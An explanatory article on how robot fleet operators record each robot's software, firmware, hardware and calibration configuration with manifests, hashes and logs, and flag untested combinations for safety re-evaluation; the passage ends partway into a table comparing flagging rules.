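# How robot fleets track which AI models are running and flag new combinations for safety re-evaluation

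## What a robot's model configuration is and why it can need testing again

A robot fleet is a group of robots that one organisation operates together, such as hospital delivery robots or warehouse robots that move goods, usually through shared software that assigns work, collects logs and distributes updates. Each robot runs several pieces of software at once. Some of these are learned models, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers, software suppliers and operators replace the pieces at different times. Two robots with the same product name can therefore run different combinations, and a robot can begin work with a combination that nobody has tested as a whole.

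Part of the appeal of a fleet is that its robots can share what one of them learns. Boston Dynamics advertises that once one of its Atlas humanoid robots learns a task, the owner can immediately copy that task to the entire fleet. How well this works depends on how alike the robots are. A robot may fail at a task that another robot learned if its camera sits at a slightly different angle.

### The layers of a robot's software

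Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes three layers of software on Figure 03, a humanoid with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. The top layer, System 2, is the planner. It takes in the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and produces a sequence of goals as numerical codes. The middle layer, System 1, is the policy, a learned model that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot actions. It uses the planner's codes, camera images, touch and joint positions to set a target for every joint 200 times a second. The lowest layer, System 0, is the motion controller. It runs 1,000 times a second, converting the joint targets into motor commands and keeping the robot balanced.

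The layers of Helix 02, which Figure presents as one neural system, have separate origins. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and says the 10-million-parameter network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. System 1 is tied more closely to the hardware. It uses palm cameras and fingertip sensors that are new in Figure 03, and Figure says it had not previously demonstrated policies that depend on them. An older robot without those sensors could not supply the inputs System 1 needs.

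Figure's announcement leaves out safety functions, firmware and calibration, which also affect how a robot moves. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes the loops that carry out a task from a "protection path", which detects dangerous conditions and blocks or limits the motors within a set response time. The protection path may run on a separate controller or in the electronics that drive the motors. This kind of mechanism is a safety layer, meaning that it limits or stops the robot whatever the policy outputs. NVIDIA offers one commercial version, Halos for Robotics, which combines a hardware platform with its own safety software.

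Not all companies use the term this way. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the "always on" safety layer of the humanoid Digit as a learned network of fewer than a million parameters that keeps the robot upright while it reaches and lifts. Because that network produces the robot's movement, it is a motion controller rather than a separate check on one.

Firmware is the low-level software inside devices such as motor drives and cameras. Calibration is a set of measured values that relate sensor readings to the robot's body, such as the exact position of a wrist camera. These values are specific to each robot, and *Physical AI* warns against copying them to another robot just because the parts have the same names.

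Some layers depend on each other more tightly than others. In NVIDIA's *VLA Workflow*, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes images and instructions as input and outputs a code of 64 numbers, which a controller called SONIC decodes into joint commands 50 times a second. The code was learned during SONIC's training, so retraining SONIC could change it, and the same policy output would then move the robot differently. In another NVIDIA workflow, a navigation policy sends velocity commands to the controller. A velocity means the same thing to any controller, so replacing the controller should affect the robot's behavior less, although the new one might still brake or turn differently.

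### Who supplies the layers and when they change

One robot can contain the work of several companies. NVIDIA (2026) announced a reference humanoid for research laboratories with a body from Unitree, five-fingered hands from Sharpa, and an onboard computer and models from NVIDIA. Unitree is due to sell it from late 2026. A laboratory that buys such a robot may also supply a model of its own. In the workflow NVIDIA sets out for its GR00T family of robot models, developers record demonstrations, train a policy on them, test it in simulation and install it on the robot. Established manufacturers also bring in outside models. Boston Dynamics, for example, is working with Google DeepMind on foundation models for its Atlas robot.

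These suppliers release updates on separate schedules. NVIDIA's *GR00T-WholeBodyControl Documentation* lists a separate release history for the controller code. The first release, on 12 November 2025, supplied a controller for two versions of the policy model, GR00T N1.5 and N1.6, while the later workflow pairs version N1.7 with SONIC. A developer may retrain a policy whenever new demonstrations come in. Firmware tends to change when a device maker fixes a fault, and grippers tend to be replaced when they break or the supplier discontinues them. Technicians often recalibrate the robot after such repairs, which changes the configuration again even if no company has released anything.

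A robot's models can also change without anyone at the site doing anything. According to The Robot Report, Boston Dynamics updates the models in an inspection product, AIVI-Learning, in the cloud, so customers don't have to run a software update or schedule downtime. These models read displays and check for objects; they do not control the robot's legs. But a supplier could replace a cloud-hosted planner in the same way, and the robot's behaviour might then change with no new file on the robot.

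The upper layers can change completely while the lower ones stay the same. In a grocery-shopping demonstration, Agility Robotics directed Digit's learned controller with an object detector and a conventional step-by-step planner. It has also directed the controller with a research preview of Google's Gemini model. A test with one of these planners shows little about what instructions the other will send to the controller.

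### Components, configurations and what a test covers

A component is any separately replaceable part that affects the robot's behaviour. It may be a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a prompt, a controller, firmware, a calibration file, a camera or a gripper. A configuration is the full set of component versions active on one robot at one time. Replacing a single component creates a new configuration, even if the product name stays the same. Operators can record a configuration in a manifest, which is a machine-readable list of its components. They can compare two manifests by computing a single code, called a fingerprint, from each.

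Evaluation is the testing and analysis that support a claim about how safely and how well a configuration performs a task. Re-evaluation is new safety testing or analysis after a change, and can range from one targeted test to a full assessment.

*Physical AI* treats the configuration, rather than the model, as the unit that developers validate. Its example is a fleet of robots that uncap laboratory vials. Each new uncapping policy comes with a list of the image processing, action units, controller settings, firmware and hardware revisions that belong with it, because new weights combined with an old action convention can cause an unintended movement. Suppose the old policy gave distances in centimetres, the new one gives them in millimetres, and the software between policy and motors still reads centimetres. The hand will then try to move ten times too far. Both policies may have passed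 their own tests, because the fault appears only when the new policy runs with the old software.

A test result also depends on conditions outside the robot. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* that any claim of trustworthiness holds only for a stated configuration, body, set of tasks, environment, and division of authority between the robot and the people around it. They consider a label such as "indoor operation" too broad because it omits factors that directly affect risk, such as payload and how close people come to the robot. In Figure's best-known demonstration, Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions. By this standard, the demonstration is evidence only about Figure 03 doing that task in that kitchen. Using the robot in a different kitchen, or in the same kitchen with a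 child present, would require new evidence.

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando goes further and includes the working routine in what developers should evaluate. His example is a hospital delivery robot that is still inside its map but outside the conditions covered by the existing evidence, because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed how they work. He also points out that, besides the success rate, an update to a prompt or a model can change the timing of actions, the number of false stops and the workload of the people nearby. A test that counts only completed tasks would miss these other effects.

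These three works explain why an old test result may stop applying, but they do not establish how often this happens. The vial robots are an illustration, Yang and colleagues' paper is a survey, and Ando's article argues for a new way of measuring. The works also do not show that every change invalidates earlier results. Yang and colleagues accept that a minor change may need only targeted regression testing, which means repeating selected earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse. They would re-evaluate the whole system only after larger changes, such as a new robot body or a new kind of hazard.

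A robot's behaviour can also drift while its configuration stays the same. *Physical AI* mentions worn gripper pads, camera mounts that move and motors that warm up during a shift. A list of components would not show these changes, because none of them involves a new version of anything.

### A fleet of 500 robots

An invented fleet makes the scale of the problem easier to see. A company operates 500 warehouse robots under one product name. Its sites install updates on different dates, and its repair workshops fit whichever cameras and grippers are in stock. Across the fleet there are now three versions of the planner, four of the policy and two of the controller, together with five camera-and-gripper revisions. If every version can run with every other, the number of possible configurations is

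3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120.

The company then releases a fifth policy version. The new policy can run with any of the three planners, two controllers and five hardware revisions, which adds 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 configurations and brings the total to 150. If the company later withdraws one of the old policies from every robot, the total returns to 120, but 30 of those did not exist before the update. The number of configurations in a fleet can therefore stay the same for years while most of the configurations change.

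The effect of one new version depends on which component it belongs to:

| Component | Versions now | Configurations that one more version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 |
| Policy | 4 | 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 |
| Controller | 2 | 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 |
| Camera and gripper | 5 | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 |

A new controller version adds the most configurations because the controller has the fewest versions, so each one appears in a larger share of the combinations. The number of configurations added does not measure danger, since a small correction to the controller adds 60, the same as a complete replacement.

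The figure of 120 includes every possible combination, whether or not any robot runs it. If the robots were spread evenly, each configuration would have about four of them, but a well-managed fleet might have most of its robots on five or six configurations and only a few on others. Incompatibility also reduces the number of usable combinations. If one of the four policies works with only one of the two controllers, 15 combinations are unusable and 105 remain.

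On the other hand, the example leaves out several components. Two versions of the motor firmware would double the count to 240. Each robot also has its own calibration values, and if these were counted strictly, the 500 robots would have 500 different configurations. *Physical AI* proposes letting each robot keep its own calibration but requiring technicians to obtain it by a specified procedure and within a specified tolerance. An operator could then treat all robots that meet the tolerance as equivalent when counting configurations. The number of configurations therefore depends partly on which differences the operator decides to count.

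Suppose the company tested its fifth policy before release only on robots with the newest planner, controller and gripper. That test covered one of the 30 new configurations. The company may have good results for each component in the other 29 without having tested any of those combinations. Figures for the whole fleet may not reveal a problem among them. For example, suppose each gripper revision is on 100 robots, and the update raises task success from 95% to 98% on four revisions but lowers it to 90% on the fifth. The fleet average rises to 96.4%, even though the failure rate doubles on 100 robots.

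Testing all 30 combinations at every site and for every task would be slow and expensive, and many tests would probably find nothing. Testing only one and assuming the rest behave the same way could put people near a robot whose faults nobody has looked for. People disagree about what should trigger re-evaluation. One view is that engineers should sort changes in advance by their possible effect on safety and re-evaluate only when that effect could be significant. Another is that safety should rest on limits to what the robots do, with re-evaluation when their behaviour departs from what earlier tests support, whatever components they are running.

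## How a fleet records which components each robot is running

An operator needs to know what each robot is running now and what it was running when something went wrong. To track this reliably, the operator compares the configuration it intended for each robot with the one the robot reports, and keeps the history of both. A list of the updates sent isn't enough, because some robots will have been offline and others will have failed to install them.

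### From the intended configuration to the robot's report

Viam sells software for managing robots and other connected machines. According to Viam's *Fleet deployment*, its cloud service stores the intended configuration, and each machine downloads it and changes its own software to match. Operators put settings that many machines share into a template called a fragment, and add variables or overrides for values that differ. Viam creates a new revision every time someone saves a fragment, according to its *Reuse configuration with fragments*. An operator can therefore refer to the exact state of the template on a given day.

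The next step is to send the new configuration, which machines normally pick up within seconds, according to Viam's *Roll out a new model to a fleet*. A software module restarts when it updates, which can be a problem because the robot may be holding something. Viam's *Manage software versions and rollouts* describes a maintenance window for avoiding this. The operator sets up a sensor that returns "true" when the machine is free for maintenance, and Viam's software holds back all changes until then. In the meantime, the server has the new configuration and the robot still has the old one, so the record needs separate entries for sending an update and for running it.

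The robot should then report what it has loaded into memory, because a new file may sit on the disk for hours while the old version still controls the arm. The report can also reveal a failed installation. In an example from FieldOps, a general device-management product, a device downloads a new package and then checks in with the old version.

Finally, the operator compares the two configurations. Viam's fleet dashboard shows which machines are online but not which versions they have, so the operator writes a script that connects to each machine, reads its configuration revision and checks it against the expected one. A match shows that the machine received the revision, but not that every model in it started. Viam separately advises operators to search the logs for models that failed to load because they were incompatible with the software that prepares their inputs. Some products have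 the comparison built in. Locai, a small product for running AI models on devices, tracks the desired and applied configurations of each device.

### A manifest and its fingerprint

Robot W-317 belongs to the invented fleet of 500 warehouse robots. Its manifest might look like this, with the long codes shortened:

```yaml
configuration:
  planner:         {version: 3,   sha256: 91c4…07}
  planner_prompt:  {version: 12,  sha256: e05b…3a}
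  policy:          {version: 5,   sha256: 4fd2…c8, units: mm}
  controller:      {version: 2,   sha256: b716…5e}
  safety_layer:    {version: 1.4, sha256: 08aa…91}
  motor_firmware:  {version: 4.1, sha256: 63f9…d4}
  camera_gripper:  {revision: 4}
  calibration:     {procedure: 2, within_tolerance: true}
this_robot:
  name: W-317
  reported_at: 2026-09-14T06:02:11Z
  serial_numbers: [C-20881, G-11052]
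  calibration_file: {measured: 2026-09-02, sha256: d37e…16}
fingerprint: 7be0…42
```

Each `sha256` value is a hash, a code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. The manifest includes hashes because two files with the same version name may differ. balena's software manages fleets of connected devices. Its *Identical releases across multiple fleets* warns that building a release twice from the same source can give different results if outside software it includes has changed in between. balena lets customers export the exact release they tested and install it in another fleet.

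The fingerprint is also a hash, computed over the first block of the manifest:

fingerprint = SHA-256(`configuration` block, in a fixed order and format)

Without a fixed order, two robots with identical components could produce different fingerprints because their software listed the components in different orders. The fingerprint calculation leaves out the `this_robot` block, whose contents are unique to each robot. For calibration, it uses only the procedure and the tolerance check, in line with *Physical AI*.

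SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, so even among a million different manifests, the chance that any two share a fingerprint by accident is below 1 in 10^65. An operator can therefore treat equal fingerprints as equal configurations and use them to look up whether anyone has tested a combination. The operator also needs to store the manifests, because a changed fingerprint doesn't show which component changed, and finding out requires comparing the manifests.

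### The history of one robot

A manifest describes a robot at one moment. The history goes into an event log, which is append-only, meaning that people and programs can add entries but can't edit or delete old ones. Part of one day's log for W-317 might contain these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:10 | An engineer changes the intended policy from version 4 to version 5 |
| 05:41 | The robot finishes downloading version 5 and checks its hash |
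| 06:02 | The robot restarts its policy program and reports fingerprint 7be0…42 |
| 09:27 | A technician replaces a broken gripper, which changes the hardware from revision 4 to revision 5 |
| 09:50 | After recalibration, the robot reports fingerprint c19d…8b, which differs from the intended one |
| 10:15 | The robot drops a crate |

The log shows that when the robot dropped the crate, it had been using a new gripper for less than half an hour. An investigator who looked only at the intended configuration would assume that the robot had a revision 4 gripper.

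Matching incidents to configurations by time alone can also cause mistakes. Between 05:41 and 06:02, the robot had policy 5 on its disk but was still running policy 4. If it had dropped the crate at 05:50, someone working from the download time would have blamed the wrong policy. Writing the current fingerprint into every motion log is safer because nobody has to reconstruct the order of events or rely on the robot's clock.

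*Physical AI* recommends keeping an operating record as well as the configuration. The record includes what the robot observed, the action it intended, the measured response, any human intervention and the verified outcome. An investigator could then tell, for example, whether the policy commanded too weak a grip or the gripper failed to deliver the commanded force.

To make later editing visible, the log software can include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

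hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n + hash of entry n−1)

If someone alters the 09:27 entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored at 09:50. A person with full control of the log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. The operator can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as a customer or an auditor.

### Pinned versions and "latest"

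An operator can specify a version in two main ways. One is to pin an exact version, which the robot keeps until someone changes the setting. The other is to follow "latest", so that the robot installs each new version as the supplier publishes it. Viam makes "latest" the default for both software modules and models. In its instructions, however, Viam describes this option as simpler but less safe for production machines, because they automatically install any new version in the registry.

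Viam also lets operators pin a machine to a tag, a label they can move from one revision to another. Test machines might follow a tag named "development" and production machines one named "stable". Once the test machines have run a new revision without trouble, an engineer moves the "stable" tag to it and all the production machines update. This lets the operator approve a revision before production machines run it, but a record that says only "pinned to stable" is incomplete because the tag may refer to a different revision next week.

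The problem is worse when the rule is "latest". Two robots can follow that rule correctly and still run different models, because one last contacted the server before a release and the other after it. The intended configuration can also change without anyone at the operator editing it. Whatever rule the operator chooses, the record should therefore include the exact version the rule selected for each robot and when it was selected.

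balena offers the same choice between pinning a device to a release and tracking the latest one. Its device list has one column for the target release and another for the release policy, which reads "Pinned" for a pinned device. Having both makes it easier to see whether a version is there by decision or by default. Even so, the operator should check what arrives. On balena's support forum, a user named kodali, in *Target Release "track latest" not working*, reported that the setting repeatedly moved devices back to a release several months old, and that pinning them by hand was the only way to keep them up to date. One complaint is little evidence of how common the fault is, but an operator that recorded only "latest" for those devices would have had the wrong version on file.

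Pinning also keeps a robot on a version with a known fault until someone updates the pin. It still seems the better choice for components that affect movement, provided a named person is responsible for reviewing the pins when a supplier announces a fix.

### What fleet products leave out

Fleet products keep fairly good records of the software they deliver. Viam's *Fleet Management* describes a history page where users can see their own and their colleagues' configuration changes and restore an earlier configuration. If two people edit the same configuration at once, the later save overwrites the earlier one, so an engineer may accidentally remove a colleague's change. Roboflare, a small fleet product, gives each robot its own event log and deployment status. Engineers undo an update by deploying the previous release again, which appears as a new entry.

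Fleet records are less complete for components that don't arrive as a software package. Viam's instructions on managing versions cover modules, model packages, configuration revisions and Viam's own programs, but not how to record prompts, calibration or models that run on another company's servers. An operator could fill part of this gap by storing its prompts as versioned files and delivering them like any other software. Otherwise, a prompt that an engineer types into a separate planning service won't appear in the fleet record.

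Calibration data are harder to track because they originate on the robot. The *LeRobot documentation*, for Hugging Face's open-source robot learning library, describes a calibration function that collects values such as motor offsets from the individual machine. The central server has no copy unless the operator arranges for the robot to send one. PickNik's MoveIt Pro, which plans and controls arm movements, keeps a robot's critical settings together in a package called `robot_config`. A single package is easier to version and hash than settings stored in several places, but someone still has to save a new version after each recalibration.

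Some hardware changes leave no electronic trace. A camera can usually report its serial number, but a rubber fingertip can't, so the technician who replaces a fingertip has to scan a label or fill in a form. If the technician skips this step, the record will miss the change.

A cloud-hosted model has no file on the robot to hash, but the operator can log the model's name, the time of each request and any version identifier the supplier returns. If the supplier replaces the model under the same name, as Boston Dynamics can do with the inspection models it updates in the cloud, the log may look the same before and after. To know which version is running, the operator needs the supplier either to provide model names that each refer to one fixed version or to agree to give notice of changes.

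### How far an operator can trust the report

The record described so far depends on accurate reports from the robot. A bug could make the robot report the version it was supposed to load instead of the one it actually loaded, and an attacker could make it send the expected fingerprint regardless of what it was running. Several techniques reduce this risk.

In the simplest method, the robot hashes each file just before loading it and compares the result with the published hash. This catches damaged downloads and files that someone has altered. It doesn't protect against compromised software on the robot, which can send the right hash without computing it.

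Signing a model adds evidence of where it came from. The developer computes a hash for each of the model's files and signs the list with a private key. The robot checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses to load the model if the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved those files and that nobody has changed them since. Older versions have valid signatures too, so an attacker or a careless technician could reinstall one with a known fault unless the robot also enforces a minimum version. A signature also doesn't show that anyone tested the model with this robot's controller and gripper.

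Both of these techniques protect the files, but the operator also needs to know that the report came from the right robot. Uptane, a framework for securing software updates in ground vehicles, deals with a similar problem. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run parts such as the brakes and engine. Each ECU signs a description of its installed software, called an "ECU version manifest", and sends it to a main unit in the vehicle. The main unit combines these into a signed manifest for the whole vehicle and sends it to the manufacturer's server. The server compares this manifest with its inventory and selects the software each ECU should install next.

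A robot manufacturer could adapt this design by treating the motor drives, cameras and main computer as the ECUs. Its security would depend on keeping the signing keys secret. Some small devices use symmetric keys, where the same key both creates and checks a signature, so anyone who stole the server's copies could forge reports from the devices. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* therefore recommends storing such keys on an isolated server, apart from the inventory database. Even with secure storage, a signed manifest shows only that something with access to the device's key produced it, so an attacker who has taken over the device can sign a false one.

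Remote attestation addresses this weakness by having separate hardware keep the record of what the computer loaded. Many computers contain a security chip with its own private key and a set of registers that software can add to but can't freely overwrite. As the computer starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip, which updates a register:

new register value = SHA-256(old register value + hash of the next program)

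The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. To check a robot, the operator's server sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the register values, and the server compares the register values with those that approved software would produce. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. Malicious software that loads later can't restore the expected value, because it can only add more hashes to the register.

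Attestation covers only what the software measured. If measurement stops once the operating system has started, a policy that the robot loads afterwards won't affect the registers. To include the policy, the robot's manufacturer would have to program the software that loads it to hash the weights first and send the result to the chip. The registers also record programs only as they were when they loaded, so an attack that later alters a program in memory may leave no sign. Attestation also doesn't detect physical changes, such as a worn gripper or a camera that has moved.

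Hashing files as they load would probably be enough to catch everyday mistakes, such as failed downloads and forgotten restarts. Signatures and attestation matter more when someone might tamper with a robot, or when the operator has to convince an outsider that its records are accurate.

### Recording why a version was released

The manifest shows that W-317 is running policy 5, but not why anyone considered it ready for use. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source research system that records this part of a policy's history. First, AI agents review rollouts, which are recorded attempts by a robot at a task, and sort them into those suitable for training and those to set aside. Before training starts, the system freezes the chosen set in a file called a dataset lock.

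Of the linked files that follow, one describes the new policy and includes the hash of its weights, the hash of the dataset lock, the version of the training code and the policy it descends from. Another summarises the evaluation trials, including safety problems and any stage of the task at which the new policy did worse than its predecessor. The last is a deployment ticket, which recommends releasing the policy, holding it back, returning to an earlier version or collecting more data. It also gives the reasons, the approvals so far and the version to restore if the release goes badly. Someone reading the ticket a year later could see whether the team held a policy back because it performed worse or because they hadn't tested it enough.

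The ticket is only a recommendation. A person must confirm each deployment or rollback, and the laboratory carries it out with its own approved tools. An approved ticket for policy 5 therefore does not prove that any robot loaded policy 5, and the operator still needs the robot's report.

The researchers tested the system mainly on preparing training data. Across 500 rollouts of 25 tasks, its decisions about how to use each recording matched those of an expert panel 96.4% of the time. It accepted about four (2.1%) of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected. In sessions of 30 rollouts, it reduced the operators' average working time from 130.2 to 54.3 minutes. The researchers did not test separately whether the dataset locks and deployment tickets improve release decisions, and they have not tried the system on a distributed fleet. The paper therefore provides stronger evidence that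 a team can keep such a record with modest effort than that the record prevents unsafe releases.

### Tracing incidents to a software release

Robotaxi companies already use software releases to identify the vehicles that a fault affects. Zoox's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), covers 332 vehicles, including driverless robotaxis, that sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. Zoox identified them by the software it had released and installed between 13 March and 18 December 2025.

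A later filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), concerns 223 test vehicles running Avride's driving software with a human operator on board. The software could steer into the next lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there, sometimes with too little warning for the operator to react. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an evaluation that cited 21 incidents. Avride then reviewed these incidents along with its records of near misses and disengagements, and checked whether later updates had already fixed the behaviour. It concluded that three releases between 5 January and 26 March (RC-01-05, RC-01-23 and RC-03-26) had fixed it. A further release, RC-07-14, added a collision warning for the operator and had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August.

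An operator needs a record for each vehicle as well as a list of releases. Avride released the last of the three fixes by 26 March but did not finish installing it across the fleet until 27 April. For an incident on 10 April, an investigator could not tell from the release date whether the vehicle had that fix, and would need a record of what it was running that day.

The filing names whole releases and does not list the models, firmware or calibration inside them. That may be enough for Avride, which owns and operates all the affected vehicles and controls their driving software. The hypothetical warehouse fleet's planner, policy and controller change separately and share no release name, so that fleet would have to identify each combination by its fingerprint, as Avride identifies a release by a name such as "RC-03-26".

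An operator that records only files and versions may have no entry for a change in how it runs its vehicles, such as a new restriction on where they may go. A recall's scope can depend on such a change rather than on a software release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), about Waymo vehicles that could enter flooded roads, covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026".

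### Keeping the record accurate across a large fleet

In a large fleet, some robots will be out of contact at any moment. In slides about its Arc fleet system, Agility lists intermittent connections, on-site data storage and later reconciliation among the ways managing robots differs from running ordinary cloud software. It also requires idempotent commands, which have the same effect whether a robot receives them once or twice. This matters because a server that gets no reply can't tell whether the robot missed the command or the reply was lost, so it has to send the command again.

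A robot may keep working while offline. If W-317 last reported six hours ago, the operator knows only what it was running then, and a technician may have changed its gripper since. The record should therefore show the age of each report, and the operator should treat the configuration as unknown after a set time. The robot also needs to store its own events until it reconnects. Products handle updates to offline robots reasonably well. Roboflare creates a separate deployment for each robot so that one offline machine doesn't hold up the others, and with Locai a device that missed a change catches up when it reconnects. Until then, an offline robot still runs without the update.

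Engineers can also change a robot by logging in to it remotely, often to fix an urgent fault at a customer's site. Viam's command-line tool, for example, lets them run commands directly on a machine and transfer files. Viam says a local edit can't silently make one machine drift from the rest of the fleet, because the machine keeps returning to the central configuration. But a configuration revision doesn't on its own show whether someone has replaced a file that the configuration refers to. Hashing the files as they load would reveal the change. The operator could also log every remote session and have the robot send a new manifest when the session ends.

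Updates can also succeed only in part. Miru, which sells tools for managing robot configurations, gives a hypothetical example in *The Challenges of Application Configurations in Robotics*. An engineer sends version 2.2.1 of the code to 100 robots, then finds that 30 of them still have configuration files from version 1.5. All 100 robots have the right code, but the combination on those 30 may fail in ways that are hard to trace. In a 2026 robotics forum thread, *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, one contributor blames hard-to-explain faults on pairs of versions that nobody tested together. The contributor advises putting the firmware and the main software in one release, so that a robot installs both new versions or neither. Uptane similarly defines a bundle as a set of software images that one or more ECUs should install in the same update cycle.

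Automatic recovery can create a mixed configuration. Roboflare monitors a new application for 30 seconds after it restarts and restores the previous version if the new one stops within that time. If the same update had also changed the motor firmware through another tool, the robot would be running old software with new firmware. The operator would have intended neither this combination nor the old one, so the robot should send a complete manifest after every recovery. On Viam, where rollback is manual, an engineer who restores one component also has to check the others.

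The record takes up very little space compared with the data it describes. In the RoboLineage tests, the raw recording of a rollout averaged 72.6 MiB, and the linked history added 68 KiB, or 0.09%. If each of the 500 warehouse robots recorded 200 tasks a day at those sizes, the fleet would produce about 7.6 terabytes of recordings and about 7 gigabytes of history a day. Storing only a 32-byte fingerprint with each recording, instead of the linked history, would add 3.2 megabytes a day.

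An operator will probably have to delete most of its recordings after a few weeks or months, but it can keep manifests and event logs for years, and the law may set a minimum period. It should also keep the old model files. If it deletes the weights of policy 4, it can still use the fingerprint to identify which policy was running when a crate fell, but nobody will be able to run that policy again to find out why.

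## How a new combination is recognised and flagged

To find out whether anyone has tested a robot's configuration, an operator needs a register of evaluated configurations, which records what testers have evaluated, for which tasks and sites, and with what result. The fleet software sends a notice, called a flag, when a robot is running or about to run a configuration that the register does not cover. Searching the register is easy, but it is harder to decide which differences between configurations should count and to notice changes that are missing from the manifest.

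### The lookup

The fleet server can follow this procedure each time a robot reports its manifest:

1. Put the manifest in a standard form, with a fixed order and fixed names and units.
2. Remove the fields that engineers have agreed are irrelevant, such as the robot's name.
3. Compute the fingerprint of what remains.
4. Look up the fingerprint in the register for the robot's current task and site.
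5. Choose an action:
   - **Allow** the robot to work if the configuration passed for this task and site.
   - **Restrict** the robot if the configuration passed only under limits, such as a lower speed.
   - **Hold** the robot and raise a flag if the register has no entry.
   - **Roll back** and raise a flag if the configuration failed or an engineer has withdrawn its entry. If the operator can't restore an earlier configuration that passed, hold the robot instead.

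*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a similar check, with the options to allow, restrict, deny or escalate. It also covers conditions a fingerprint can't show, such as the robot's health, the people supervising it and whether its fallback functions are available.

Restricting a robot works only if the job scheduler can represent the restriction. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) proposes a fleet registry that lists each capability of each robot as ready, busy, degraded, restricted or offline. With only "online" and "offline", a scheduler might give a restricted robot a job outside its limits.

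Holding a robot should mean giving it no new work rather than cutting its power, which could cause an accident while it is balancing or carrying something. *Physical AI* points out that some firmware updates cannot be rolled back, so the operator needs a tested recovery image or maintenance procedure for them.

Robot W-317, whose log appeared earlier, reported the fingerprint c19d…8b after its gripper changed from revision 4 to revision 5. Suppose the register contained these entries:

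| Fingerprint | Task | Site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7be0…42 | Lifting crates | Warehouse A | Passed |
| c19d…8b | Lifting crates | Warehouse B | Passed |
| c19d…8b | Sorting parcels | Warehouse A | Passed for parcels under 2 kg |

Robot W-317 lifts crates in Warehouse A. The server removes the robot's name, serial numbers and calibration file from the manifest, computes the fingerprint and finds no entry for that task at that site. The pass from Warehouse B doesn't count, because the crates there may be lighter or the shelves lower, so the server holds the robot and raises a flag.

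A supervisor could still send W-317 to sort parcels under 2 kg. Restoring old software wouldn't undo the gripper change, but the technician could fit a spare revision 4 gripper if the workshop had one. In the log, W-317 went back to work without a hold and dropped a crate at 10:15. A hold would have prevented that drop, whether or not the new gripper caused it.

The server can check a software update before sending it, by calculating the fingerprint each robot would have afterwards and looking it up. If a robot's new configuration has no entry, the robot keeps running the old one while engineers review the update. A repair workshop could do the same by scanning a part before fitting it.

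### Standard forms and dropped fields

ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, already applies the first three steps to the messages that programs send each other. It converts the description of a message type to a standard text format and hashes the text with SHA-256, according to ROS's *Function rcl_calculate_type_hash*. The spacing has to be the same everywhere, so a third-party version of the code, ros2_types' *hash.rs*, specifies which separators to use. It also removes every field's default value before hashing.

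Whether a field is irrelevant depends on what the hash is for. Default values may not matter for checking that two programs can read each other's messages, but they could matter a great deal for safety. If an update raised a default speed from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second, a robot that received no explicit speed would move twice as fast, and the hash would not change.

ROS 2 descriptions also currently leave out constants, according to ROS's *type description interfaces*. If one program uses 2 to mean "slow" and an updated program uses it to mean "fast", their message types could still have the same hash. An operator that drops a field from its fingerprint should record the reason and have someone check that the field doesn't affect the robot's movement.

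Changes to the standard form can cause false alarms. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), a manual for the safety software on its industrial robots, describes a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings. Upgrading the settings to a newer format may change it. Similarly, adding one field to a fleet's manifest would change the fingerprints of all 500 warehouse robots at once. The operator can avoid most of these flags by recalculating the register's fingerprints from the stored manifests, as long as it can find the correct value of the new field for each old test.

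ROS also generates separate hashes for the parts of a description, such as a service's request and response. A fleet operator can do the same for the software, hardware and safety settings in its manifests, so that a reviewer sees at once which part changed.

### Three rules for deciding what is new

The strictest rule flags every configuration without an exact match in the register, so it catches any change that appears in the manifest. But if the match includes each robot's calibration file, a test on one robot never covers another, and every recalibration raises a flag. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless flags may start approving them without reading them.

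Another rule is to treat combinations that differ only in harmless ways as the same when looking for a match. W-317's fingerprint already does this for calibration. Grouping prevents many false alarms, but the engineers may be wrong about which differences are harmless. Small differences can also add up. Suppose the engineers accept a revision B camera bracket because it is close to the tested revision A, and later accept revision C because it is close to B. Revision C may be too different from A for the original test to apply. Engineers should compare each new part with the one that testers used.

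The most permissive of the three rules flags a configuration only if it contains a pair of components that nobody has tested together. Suppose these three combinations have passed:

- policy 5, controller 1 and gripper 4
- policy 5, controller 2 and gripper 5
- policy 4, controller 1 and gripper 5

A rule that flags only untested pairs of components can miss a problem that involves three. Suppose a robot starts running policy 5 with controller 1 and gripper 5, and each pair has been tested but the three have not been tested together. The rule raises no flag. But policy 5 might move faster than policy 4, controller 1 brake later than controller 2, and gripper 5 weigh more than gripper 4, so that the arm overshoots only when all three are present. The rule also raises false alarms, because a new version of any component forms untested pairs with everything else on the robot, including components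 it hardly affects.

The table compares the rules on five changes, assuming that the pair rule uses the same groups of harmless differences as the grouping rule.

| Change | Exact match | Match after grouping | Untested pair |
|---|---|---|---|
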